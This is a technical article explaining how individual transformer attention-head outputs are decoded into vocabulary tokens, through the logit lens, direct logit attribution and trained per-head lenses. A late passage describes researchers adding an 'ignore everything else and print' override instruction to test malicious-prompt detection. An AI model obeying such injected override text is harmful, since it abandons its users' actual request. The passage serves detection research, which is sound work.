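# Decoding individual attention head outputs into vocabulary tokens

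## What does an attention head write, and how can it be read as words?

Decoding attention head outputs is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their results. It applies to transformers, the kind of network behind almost all current language models. A transformer makes its prediction by adding up a large number of vectors, many of which come from small units called attention heads. A fixed procedure then turns the sum into a score for every word or word fragment the model can produce. Researchers can apply the same procedure to the vector from a single head to list the words that this head makes more or less likely on a given text.

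The example here is the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) use it in *Summing Up The Facts*, with the prefix "Fact:" added because it slightly improves the answers. Their main model, Pythia-2.8B, is openly available and has 2.8 billion parameters. It ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

### From prompt to prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A leading space can change the split. "Ralph" with a space before it is typically one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". The model then looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries.

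Every position in the text has a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It begins as the token's embedding and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: an attention layer, made up of several heads, and an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network). Each part computes an update and "writes" it to the stream by adding it. No part can overwrite what is already there, but it can cancel something by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

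At the last layer $L$ the stream at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^{l}$$

Here $x^0$ is the embedding, $a^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The sum has the same form across models, although they differ in what the MLP takes as input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the MLP takes its input after the attention layer's output has been added. In the equations of Chughtai and colleagues, the attention layer and the MLP take the same input.

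An MLP layer works on each position separately, so only attention heads can carry information from one position to another. In the Colosseum prompt, the model predicts the next token from the stream at the final position. That stream started as the embedding of the word "of", which contains no information about the Colosseum. Attention heads therefore have to bring in whatever distinguishes this prompt from the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

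Finally, the model normalises the last stream vector, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a head affects the prediction only by changing the differences between logits.

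### One head, step by step

A single head at the final position, "of", compares that position only with itself and earlier ones. It multiplies the stream at "of" by one learned matrix to get a query, and the stream at each of the compared positions, including "of", by another to get a key. The dot product of the query and each key, divided by the square root of their dimension, measures how well the two match. A softmax over these scores gives the attention weights $\alpha_j$, which are positive and add up to one.

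A third matrix, $W_V^h$, turns the stream at each position $j$ into a value vector. Value vectors are short, often 64 or 128 entries. The head takes the weighted sum of them, then multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O^h$, which brings it back to the full width of the stream:

$$a^{h} = \Big(\sum_{j} \alpha_j\, x_j W_V^{h}\Big) W_O^{h}$$

This vector $a^h$ is the head output to be decoded. (The formula leaves out biases and the normalisation at the start of each layer.) Suppose the head puts a weight of 0.8 on the last token of "Colosseum" and 0.2 on "country". The value and output matrices transform each token's vector, and the head's output is 0.8 times the first result plus 0.2 times the second. The queries and keys set these weights, which determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what gets moved.

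Usual descriptions of the transformer do not look like this. They stack the weighted sums from all the heads of a layer end to end, in one long vector, and multiply that by one large output matrix. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, point out that this seems to rule out reading a single head, because every head has to go through the shared multiplication before it reaches the stream. Elhage and colleagues had already supplied the answer, which is to cut the large matrix into one slice of rows per head. Writing $r^h$ for the weighted sum of head $h$:

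$$\begin{bmatrix} r^{1} & r^{2} & \cdots & r^{H}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1}\\ W_O^{2}\\ \vdots\\ W_O^{H}\end{bmatrix} = r^{1}W_O^{1} + r^{2}W_O^{2} + \cdots + r^{H}W_O^{H}$$

Each entry of the product is a sum of terms, and each term multiplies one entry of the long vector by one entry of the matrix. Every entry of the long vector belongs to exactly one head, so grouping the terms by head splits the product exactly into one contribution per head. This holds for any transformer with this kind of attention layer. Some models also add a bias vector after the output matrix, and that vector belongs to the layer as a whole. Programmers prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

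Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so this slicing gives 384 head outputs at every position. The head-by-head sum is now common notation, and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) presents it in its background section without justification.

The final stream is an exact sum of contributions, but it is easy to read too much into the sum because the contributions depend on one another. Heads in the same layer do not affect each other, but a head in layer 20 takes as input a stream that already contains everything from layers 1 to 19. Doubling an early head's output would change what the later layers compute, and the final prediction could move in almost any way.

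### The logit lens

The idea of turning internal vectors into words predates the work on single heads. In the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied GPT-2's last normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after each intermediate layer, and called this the logit lens. The output was not guaranteed to be sensible, because the unembedding normally receives only the last layer's vector.

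The decoded tokens were mostly sensible. The top token was sometimes nonsense when read after the earliest layers, but in later layers it tended to be a word of the right general type, and then a better guess, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. On the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at one stage and later the correct "oregressive". In a passage that repeated the rare word "plasma", however, the right token rose to the top only in the very last layers.

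Nostalgebraist also asked why the lens works at all. A model could behave identically even if every layer first rotated the stream in some arbitrary way, but the lens would show garbage on it. Two features of real transformers make such rotations less likely. Each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it, so a direction in the stream tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer. The usual training penalty on large weights also favours many small changes over a few big ones. This argument is plausible but not a proof. Nostalgebraist admits that it is hard to reconcile with another observation in the post, that the input token disappears from the lens's output almost immediately after the first layer.

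The lens shows the state of the stream after a layer has done its work. It does not show which component changed it. But the stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each summand and then adding:

$$x^{L}W_U = x^{0}W_U + \sum_{l,h} a^{l,h}W_U + \sum_{l} m^{l}W_U$$

Each head's term in the equation gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the lens makes sense for the whole residual stream, it is natural to try it on a single term. A notebook linked in a May 2021 edit to the original post decodes attention layers and MLP layers separately, though not individual heads. The equation leaves out the final normalisation, which is not linear. The version that accounts for it is called direct logit attribution. Some researchers also replace the unembedding with a trained lens, a map fitted for this purpose.

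Chughtai and colleagues did this for head L23H22 (layer 23, head 22) of Pythia-2.8B on the Colosseum prompt. The head promotes "Italy" most, with a score of 1.257, followed by "Italian" at 1.179, while "Rome" is a little lower at 0.938. When the same sentence is about the Eiffel Tower, the head promotes "France", "French" and "Paris". These lists show roughly what the head adds.

Not every head's output can be read this way. The multiplication works on any vector of the right length and always returns a ranked list, even if the list is meaningless. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for components to pass information to one another. If a head writes mainly into those other dimensions, the multiplication will still return a top ten words, but there is little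 reason to expect them to describe what the head does.

### Reading an output and reading the weights

A second technique looks similar but is used to answer a different question. A head always applies its value and output matrices one after the other, so one can multiply them together in advance. The product, $W_{OV}^h = W_V^h W_O^h$, is the head's OV matrix, and the head output becomes $\sum_j \alpha_j x_j W_{OV}^h$. The OV matrix is fixed once training ends and does not depend on the prompt.

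Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, projected the OV matrix into the vocabulary on both sides, working mainly with GPT-2 medium. In effect, they pass the vectors of all vocabulary tokens through the matrix at once and decode the results, without running the model. For a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives a table of about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry is an estimate of how much attending to one token would raise the score of another.

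Such a table is useful for showing what a head does in general, which no single prompt can establish. In a small one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads were copying heads, meaning that their OV matrices mainly raise the score of whatever token the head attends to.

The table leaves out everything specific to the prompt, including the attention weights. Dar and colleagues set these weights aside, arguing that attention only mixes the source vectors. This is reasonable for studying what a head could promote, but not for determining what it did promote on a particular prompt. For example, a head whose table links "Colosseum" strongly to "Italy" adds very little of "Italy" when it attends mostly to other tokens.

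The table also leaves out the actual source vector, and in deep models this is probably the larger loss. By layer 17, the stream at "Colosseum" is no longer that token's embedding. Chughtai and colleagues build on earlier findings that the first MLP layers add facts about a subject to the stream at its last token, before the model has reached the words "country of". A table that starts from bare token vectors cannot include those additions. The problem disappears only in very small models. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes out the case of a single attention layer with no MLP, where the source vector is still the input embedding and the table directly describes the head's possible outputs, up to the attention weights.

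In a halfway procedure, Chughtai and colleagues took the real stream vector at the end of "The Colosseum", with all its added facts, and passed it through the OV matrices of several heads as if each gave that position its full attention. L17H2 produced "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman". L21H9, which usually yields a sport when the subject is an athlete, produced "fight". This does not show that L21H9 adds "fight" to the stream when the model completes the sentence about the country, because that depends on how much attention the head gives the Colosseum there.

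Yu and colleagues studied one head, L15H7 of Pythia-1.4B, by decoding its output and by reading its weights. Their prompts state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. Decoding the head's output on that prompt gives scores for "Warsaw" and "London", and the difference shows which one the head promotes more. To read the weights, they used singular value decomposition, which finds the output directions that a matrix amplifies most. One direction decoded to "Italian", "Italy", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples". This suggests that the head deals with geography in general, but only the decoded output shows what it adds when the question is about Poland.

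### Changing the output

Decoding describes a vector but doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on it. To test that, researchers intervene in the model while it runs.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measures the effect on the prediction. Activation patching replaces the output with the same component's output on another input. For example, one could take a head's output from the Eiffel Tower prompt, insert it into the Colosseum run and measure how far the scores shift from "Italy" towards "France". Ferrando and colleagues caution that replacing an output with zeros can put a model into states it never reaches in ordinary use, which makes the result harder to interpret.

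A head's direct effect on the prediction goes straight from its own term in the final sum to the logits, while its indirect effect passes through later heads and MLP layers, which take the changed stream as input. Ordinary ablation and patching measure both effects together. A refinement called path patching replaces the head's output along only one route. Decoding a head's output with the unembedding shows only the direct effect. For example, a head whose decoded list contains no countries might still change the answer from "Albania" to "Italy" because a later head uses its output to find the word "Colosseum".

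## How does the model's own output matrix turn a head's output into token scores?

Multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix gives one score per token. These scores are not yet the head's contributions to the final logits, because they leave out the final normalisation, the only step between a head's output and the logits that does not split into a sum. Direct logit attribution (DLA), the standard way of scoring a head, handles this by taking the normalisation's scale factor from the full residual stream and holding it fixed.

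### The final normalisation

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight from $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant from $\beta$. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and so divides by the root mean square of the entries. RMSNorm usually has no $\beta$.

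Most of LayerNorm is easy to handle. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear, so they split across the components just as the unembedding does. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that these steps can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. Here that means multiplying the unembedding by $\gamma$ once, in advance. The constant $\beta$ adds the same amounts to the logits on every prompt and is not part of any head's output.

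That leaves the division by $\sigma$, which depends on the whole vector. If every component doubled its output, $\sigma$ would double too and the logits would stay the same. But *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) notes that once the model has done the division, LayerNorm is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant).

Researchers therefore run the model on the prompt, record the value of $\sigma$ for the last stream vector, and treat it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a case study of a transformer that plays the board game Othello, points out that this does not change the result, because the recorded value is the one the model used.

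### Direct logit attribution

To score a head for a token $w$, one takes the head output, subtracts its mean (for LayerNorm only), multiplies by $\gamma$ and divides by the recorded scale. The dot product with the token's column of the unembedding, $u_w$, gives a logit. The last step, called centring, subtracts the average of these logits over the vocabulary, which comes to the same thing as subtracting the average column $\bar u$ from $u_w$:

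$$\mathrm{DLA}(h,w)=\frac{(a^{h}-\bar a^{h})\odot\gamma}{\sigma(x^{L})}\cdot(u_w-\bar u)$$

Here $\bar a^h$ is the mean of the entries of the head output, and is zero under RMSNorm. The scale $\sigma(x^L)$ comes from the full residual stream, not from the head. Since every component shares this scale, the scores of all the heads, the MLP layers and the embedding, plus a constant for the biases, sum to the token's centred final logit.

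Chughtai and colleagues write DLA as $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(a^h)W_U$, which can mislead because, taken literally, it would normalise each head output by itself. Elsewhere they treat LayerNorm as a scaling factor and note that the size of the accumulated residual stream affects DLA, which only makes sense if the scale comes from the full stream. A head can therefore write the same vector on two prompts and get different token scores because the other components wrote more on one of them.

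A made-up model, small enough to check by hand, shows the arithmetic. It has a stream with two entries, a vocabulary of four tokens, and RMSNorm with all weights equal to one. The unembedding vectors are:

- Italy (1, 1)
- Spain (1, −1)
- Rome (−1, 1)
- bread (−1, −1)

We can read the first entry as "is a country" and the second as "has to do with Italy". The prompt again asks which country the Colosseum is in. At the last position, the full stream is (2, 2), whose root mean square is 2, and one head contributed (1.0, 1.2) to it.

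Dividing the head output by 2 gives (0.5, 0.6). Its dot products with the token vectors are 1.1 for Italy, 0.1 for Rome, −0.1 for Spain and −1.1 for bread. The head therefore supplies 1.1 of the model's final Italy logit of 2. The rest of the model, whose outputs sum to (1.0, 0.8) before the division, supplies the other 0.9.

### What the fixed scale leaves out

Removing this head lowers Italy's logit by only about 0.01, not 1.1, because the normalization also changes. Without the head, the stream shrinks to (1.0, 0.8), whose root mean square is only about 0.91. The model then divides by 0.91 instead of 2, which enlarges what remains and brings Italy's logit to 1.99.

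Neither number is wrong. DLA breaks down the logit that the model actually produced, while the second calculation describes a run in which the head output is missing and the normalisation starts afresh. If $\sigma'$ is the scale after the removal, the effect of removal minus the DLA score is (leaving out $\gamma$ and the centring)

$$(x^{L}-a^{h})\cdot u_w\,\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{1}{\sigma'}\Big)$$

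The difference is large when removing the head changes the scale a lot, or when the rest of the model already has a strong effect on the token. The toy model exaggerates the difference because the head makes up more than half of the stream. In a real model, each head is one of hundreds of contributions.

Baroni and colleagues compared DLA with recomputing the token's score after subtracting the head's output from the final stream and redoing the normalisation. They scored every head in GPT-2 Small both ways on the correct next token, using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. On average, the DLA score differed from the recomputed change in score by 49% of the latter's average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

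They also eliminated the problem by replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed number in one normalisation layer at a time, fine-tuning GPT-2 after each replacement so that it could recover. In the resulting model the two scores agree exactly, as the algebra requires. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but intact normalisation showed a 58% discrepancy. The models without normalisation predict text slightly worse, with cross-entropy loss 0.03 to 0.1 higher on one of the test sets, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using them as stand-ins for the originals.

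An error of half the true value is large, but an earlier comparison came out much better. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked its vocabulary readings of three MLP neurons by path patching along the direct route to the logits. The results differed in magnitude but otherwise matched. The paper reports that all its other readings, including those of attention heads, also hold up under this check.

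The two findings are compatible. The first concerns the size of the scores over every head on ordinary text, and the second concerns the pattern among components that the researchers had already picked out for one task. DLA seems reasonably safe for finding which heads push a token up or down, and poor for predicting how many logits the model would lose without one of them. (A DLA score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the scale, for example when a later component erases what the head wrote.)

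### Centring and logit differences

Centring is needed because a raw logit means nothing by itself. Suppose that every unembedding vector in the toy model had an extra (3, 0) added to it. All four final logits would rise by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the head's raw scores would now be 2.6 for Italy, 1.6 for Rome, 1.4 for Spain and 0.4 for bread, and the head would appear to promote bread. Subtracting the average score, 1.5, brings back the original numbers. (In the original version the four vectors already averaged to zero, so centring changed nothing.)

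A positive centred score means that the head raises the token's logit more than it raises the average token's. Chughtai and colleagues use centred logits to study which components contribute to a correct answer. But the average covers the whole vocabulary, and most of its tens of thousands of tokens were never plausible continuations. A head that raises all country names equally would get a high centred score for "Italy" even though it doesn't raise "Italy" more than "Spain".

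For that, researchers compare two candidates directly. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\mathrm{logit}_A-\mathrm{logit}_B$$

A head's contribution to the score difference between $A$ and $B$ is its score for $A$ minus its score for $B$. Any constant added to both scores cancels, so centring doesn't affect the result. In the toy model, the head adds 1.1 − (−0.1) = 1.2 to Italy's score relative to Spain's, which multiplies the odds of Italy over Spain by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. It adds 1.0 to Italy's score relative to Rome's.

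*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses such differences to study grammar. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. Neither is a likely next word, and the logit of "has" alone would mostly reflect how strongly the model favors verbs over other words in this position. The logit difference of 3.1 isolates the choice between singular and plural. The paper's method attributes this difference mainly to the singular "report", even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer to the verb.

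The result depends on the second token, known as the foil, because anything that raises both tokens' logits equally cancels out of the difference. Chughtai and colleagues raise this objection against a well-known study of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which scored components by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". That measure finds the components that pick the right name but misses those that make the model predict a name at all, because they raise the logit of "John" just as much. The criticism is fair if the claim is to explain the whole prediction, but the logit difference is still the right tool for studying how the model chooses between the two names.

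### Splitting a head's score by source position

A head output is a weighted sum over the positions that the head attends to, so its score splits further, into one part for each position. If $\hat x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ after the normalisation at the start of the head's layer, the part of the score that comes from position $j$ is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(h,j,w)=\frac{\alpha_j\,\hat x_j W_V^{h} W_O^{h}}{\sigma(x^{L})}\cdot u_w$$

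with $\gamma$ and the centring as before. Adding these parts over all $j$ gives back the head's full score. Some models add a bias to each value vector, but since the attention weights sum to one, this contributes the same vector wherever the head attends, and one can count it among the model's constants.

Chughtai and colleagues introduced this as an extension of DLA for studying factual recall. They summed the parts over groups of tokens, such as the subject ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of"), which let them distinguish heads that draw on one group from heads that draw on both. The same year, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues derived an equivalent split for whole attention layers and single heads.

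The head in the toy model turns out to be one that draws on both. It puts a weight of 0.6 on the subject, where its value and output matrices produce (0, 2), and a weight of 0.4 on the relation, where they produce (2.5, 0). The weighted vectors are (0, 1.2) and (1.0, 0), which add up to the head output of (1.0, 1.2). After division by 2, the scores are:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain | bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
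| Subject | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Relation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Whole head | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Only the sum of the two parts singles out Italy, because the subject part doesn't separate it from Rome, which is also related to the Colosseum, and the relation part doesn't separate it from Spain, which is also a country. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the head had looked up the Colosseum's country in one step.

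The table also shows that a logit difference can hide part of a head's effect. The relation part contributes exactly zero to the Italy-minus-Spain difference, but without it the head would give Italy and Rome the same score.

By the later layers, the stream at each position has taken in information from earlier words, so a position's contribution to a token's score can't be credited only to the input word at that position. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is about to produce "time" after "Once upon a". If the second and third positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to "time", and "upon" accounts for half of the stream at the second position and a quarter at the third, then "upon" is credited with 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. In a real model, they calculate these fractions by estimating how much each position takes from every other position in each layer, then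 multiplying the estimates through the layers. This is an approximation because it treats each stream vector as a weighted average of the previous layer's vectors.

They tested whether the correction helps, using sentences in which a known earlier word determines the grammatical form of the next word. Their measure is an average that counts 1 when the method ranks that earlier word first and ½ when it ranks it second. On GPT-2 Small, the correction raised the measure from 0.45 to 0.57 in sentences where the deciding noun stood about 16 tokens before the verb. It lowered the measure from 0.74 to 0.65 where the deciding word stood directly before the predicted one, as in "these children". So the uncorrected split is often good enough over short distances. Chughtai and colleagues similarly say that their own version mostly makes sense for prompts as short as theirs, but may mislead in longer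 texts, where models can store information on tokens in between.

### Normalising the head output by itself

Another way of handling the normalisation ignores the rest of the stream. One applies the final normalisation to the head output alone, as if it were the entire stream, multiplies by the unembedding and takes a softmax:

$$p^{h}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(a^{h})\,W_U\big)$$

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, score heads like this in models that take both images and text. They place a random English word over a photograph, ask the model to transcribe it, and decode each head's output at the position where the model is about to answer. A head's score is the probability its decoded output gives to the word, averaged over 1,024 images.

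In the toy model, the head output (1.0, 1.2) has a root mean square of about 1.10, and normalising it on its own gives roughly (0.91, 1.09). The softmax then assigns 0.77 to Italy, 0.13 to Rome, 0.09 to Spain and 0.01 to bread.

If the head output is a hundred times smaller, at (0.010, 0.012), and the scale is still 2, DLA gives Italy 0.011, so the head contributes practically nothing. The self-normalised version still gives Italy about 0.77, because the normalisation scales the tiny vector back up to standard size before the softmax.

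DLA measures how much the head added to a token's logit on this prompt, while the self-normalised softmax shows which tokens the head's output points towards, however weak that output is. The softmax score suits a search for heads that carry a particular word because it lies between zero and one for every head and image, which makes averages easy to compare. It cannot show whether a high-scoring head matters to the model's answer, which Feucht and colleagues test separately by ablation.

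The self-normalised scores are not additive either. Normalised separately, the subject and relation parts of the toy head would each give Italy a logit of 1.41, for a total of 2.83, but normalising the whole head at once gives 1.99. Measuring what share of the prediction came from a head, or from one of its source positions, therefore requires the fixed scale.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, uses a simpler formula that omits the normalisation and takes the softmax of $a^h W_U$. For the toy head, this gives Italy a probability of 0.81. After the hundredfold shrinking, it gives 0.26, barely more than the 0.25 each of the four tokens would get if all were equally likely. All three versions put the tokens in the same order because they differ only by a positive factor. In a real model, the order can change if one version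 includes the learned weights $\gamma$ and another omits them. Applying a full LayerNorm to a single head output also adds $\beta$, which pushes every head's list towards the same tokens.

Lists of top tokens are therefore often comparable between papers even when the numbers beside them are not. For example, one paper can report a probability of 0.77 and another a DLA score of 1.1 for the same vector.

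### The assumption behind the method

All these versions assume that a head writes its information in the directions that the unembedding turns into token scores, but it may not. For example, the toy model's stream could have a third entry that the unembedding ignores. The full stream is then (2, 2, 2), which still has a root mean square of 2, and the head writes (1.0, 1.2, 5). Its DLA scores stay the same, with Italy at 1.1, even though most of what the head wrote is in the third entry.

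With the self-normalised version, Italy's probability drops from 0.77 to 0.45, because the large third entry counts towards the size of the vector. The drop is a hint that the head is writing somewhere else, but it doesn't show what the head writes there.

Projecting internal vectors into the vocabulary assumes that these vectors share a space with the output vocabulary, which Zhang and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. They think this assumption often holds for the residual stream because of its additive structure, but may hold less well for components within the attention and MLP layers, and in models whose representations rotate considerably from layer to layer. They recommend treating the decoded tokens as an approximation of what the final layer could decode linearly.

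A head's output is one of the terms summed into the final stream, so its DLA score is a correct share of the logit whatever the head's function, even in the first layer. It is doubtful, however, that the head's top tokens describe that function. They are most likely to do so for heads near the end of the model, because few later components remain that could use the output differently. An early head's output may serve mainly as input to later layers, in which case its top tokens can be a by-product.

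## What changes when a decoder is trained for the heads?

The unembedding picks up only some of the directions in the residual stream, so decoding a head that writes into the others gives a meaningless list of tokens. One remedy is to collect many internal vectors and train a map from them to token scores. Most work on these trained lenses fits the map to match the model's own final prediction on the same text. Direct logit attribution measures how much a head adds to a token's logit, while a trained lens estimates the model's final prediction from one internal vector, and its scores for the various components no longer sum to the logit.

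### The tuned lens

The first trained lenses were for whole layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the logit lens, which works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. The logit lens also systematically favours certain tokens. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution over many texts differs from the model's average final distribution by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final distributions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

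Belrose and colleagues attribute the logit lens's errors to two causes. First, later layers add vectors that are not zero on average. The logit lens leaves these out, so the unembedding receives a vector without a constant part it normally gets. Second, the pattern of which entries of the stream vary together changes gradually from layer to layer, and often sharply at the last one.

The tuned lens has a learned vector $b_\ell$ for the missing constant and a learned matrix $A_\ell$ for the drift:

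$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x)=\mathrm{norm}(x A_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

The normalisation and the unembedding stay as they are. Each lens starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ at zero, which makes it the logit lens, and training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution $P$ and the lens's distribution $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

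This is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the lens gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the model. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each.

How much a trained decoder helps varies. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in a 12-layer model, the tuned lens raised top-1 accuracy from 3.0% to 9.0% after the first layer and from 29.5% to 34.9% after the tenth, with no gain at the last. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a much bigger improvement in the middle layers, from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. It also applies the tuned lens to single components to trace how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". Under the logit lens, everything before layer 9 looks like noise, but under the tuned lens, an attention head in layer 5 decodes to "ever", "imaginable" and "possible".

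### One lens for every head

Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, trained a separate lens for each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. Each lens replaces the unembedding rather than adjusting its input. It is a matrix with one row for each of the 768 residual stream dimensions and one column for each vocabulary token, which gives it about 38 million parameters. Together, the 144 lenses have about 5.5 billion parameters, some 35 times as many as the model. Each lens was trained for about 250,000 steps on Book Corpus. The 12 lenses of one layer took about 1,200 GPU hours, which comes to roughly 14,000 GPU hours for all 12 layers of a model that is tiny by current standards.

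Belrose and colleagues had avoided this design. They found that learning a new unembedding takes many more steps and a larger batch size than learning a translator, and often produces a worse fit.

Sakarvadia and colleagues decoded head L10H11 with both its trained lens and the model's unembedding, and judged that trained lenses give richer interpretations. They attribute this to the unembedding having been trained only on the residual stream after the last layer. That explanation is plausible, but the L10H11 example only illustrates the difference between the two decoders and doesn't measure it.

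Sakarvadia and colleagues take their other examples from L9H8. GPT-2 Small completes "The first Black president of the United States was a member of the" with "Ku Klux Klan". For this prompt, the 50 highest-ranked tokens from L9H8's lens include "Confederacy", "Confederate", "Railroad" and an outdated racial term. They suggest that such a list might prompt an investigation of the head as a source of racial bias, and four tokens out of 50 don't justify a much stronger conclusion.

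It is also unclear whether L9H8 needed a trained lens. In a study of questions that require two steps of reasoning, Sakarvadia (2024, *Towards Interpreting Language Models*) decodes the same head with the model's own matrix and judges it sufficient for this purpose.

*Attention Lens* includes no quantitative test of whether the lenses are faithful to the model. Sakarvadia and colleagues call such a test essential but leave it to future work, and Sakarvadia's thesis still lists it as future work the following year. They also question their training target because attention heads may mostly retrieve information related to the input. In that case, a lens should perhaps aim for relevance to the input rather than agreement with the output.

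Pettyjohn (2025), in *Table manners at scale*, made it practical to train a lens for each head in models such as Llama 3 8B. The method, LoRA Lens, keeps the unembedding frozen and learns only a correction for each head, as a product of two thin matrices. Pettyjohn used the decoded tokens to find heads that contribute disproportionately to toxic text, and reports that intervening on those heads significantly reduced toxicity. This result is better evidence than a list of suggestive tokens because the intervention could have failed.

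### Why an uninformative head decodes to common words

Suppose a head writes the same vector on every prompt. Its lens then has to produce the same distribution every time, and training finds the one with the lowest average loss. The tuned lens's loss is the KL divergence with the model's distribution first, so the best constant distribution is the arithmetic mean of the model's predictions. Sakarvadia and colleagues put the lens's distribution first, which makes the best one the geometric mean of the model's predictions, rescaled to sum to one.

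The plain average and the geometric mean of a model's predictions both favour common words. Imagine ten prompts with ten different right answers. On each prompt, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80, "the" 0.11, and each of the nine other answers 0.01. "The" is never the top prediction, but its plain average is 0.11, while each answer's is 0.089. The geometric mean, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1, gives "the" 0.42 and each answer 0.06, because very low probabilities on most prompts pull a token's geometric mean down sharply.

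A lens trained this way has a default list of words that fit moderately well almost anywhere. *Attention Lens* shows a list like this for the prompt "Correct the grammar in this sentence: The apple are red." The 50 highest tokens for L9H8 begin with a newline, an opening bracket, "and", "a", "in", "of", "to", "for" and "on". The list contains no words for apples or colours. It does contain "is", the correction the sentence needs, but so would any list of common English words.

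Sakarvadia and colleagues then added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi". The list now starts with "German", "Holocaust", "Naz" and "Reich". About 20 of its 50 tokens are the same common words and punctuation marks as before, so it looks very much like the default list with new tokens added. The new tokens suggest that the head's output carries information about the word "Nazi". They do not show that the lens can detect malicious prompts, as the researchers propose, because an innocent question about German history might produce a similar list.

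When "and" tops a DLA ranking, the head raises the logit of "and". A trained lens, however, may rank "and" first by default, only because the head's output contains no information the lens can use. Subtracting the lens's average scores over many prompts would remove most of this default.

### HeadLens

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counting Circuits* that fitting every head to the final answer is a mistake. They study how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text and has 28 layers with 28 heads each, counts objects in a picture. Using activation patching, they found that only 43 of its 784 heads, or 5.5%, matter much to the count. The rest do something else, or very little, on these images. Even a head that matters may carry out an intermediate step whose output need not resemble the answer, but a lens trained on that head is still fitted to produce the answer.

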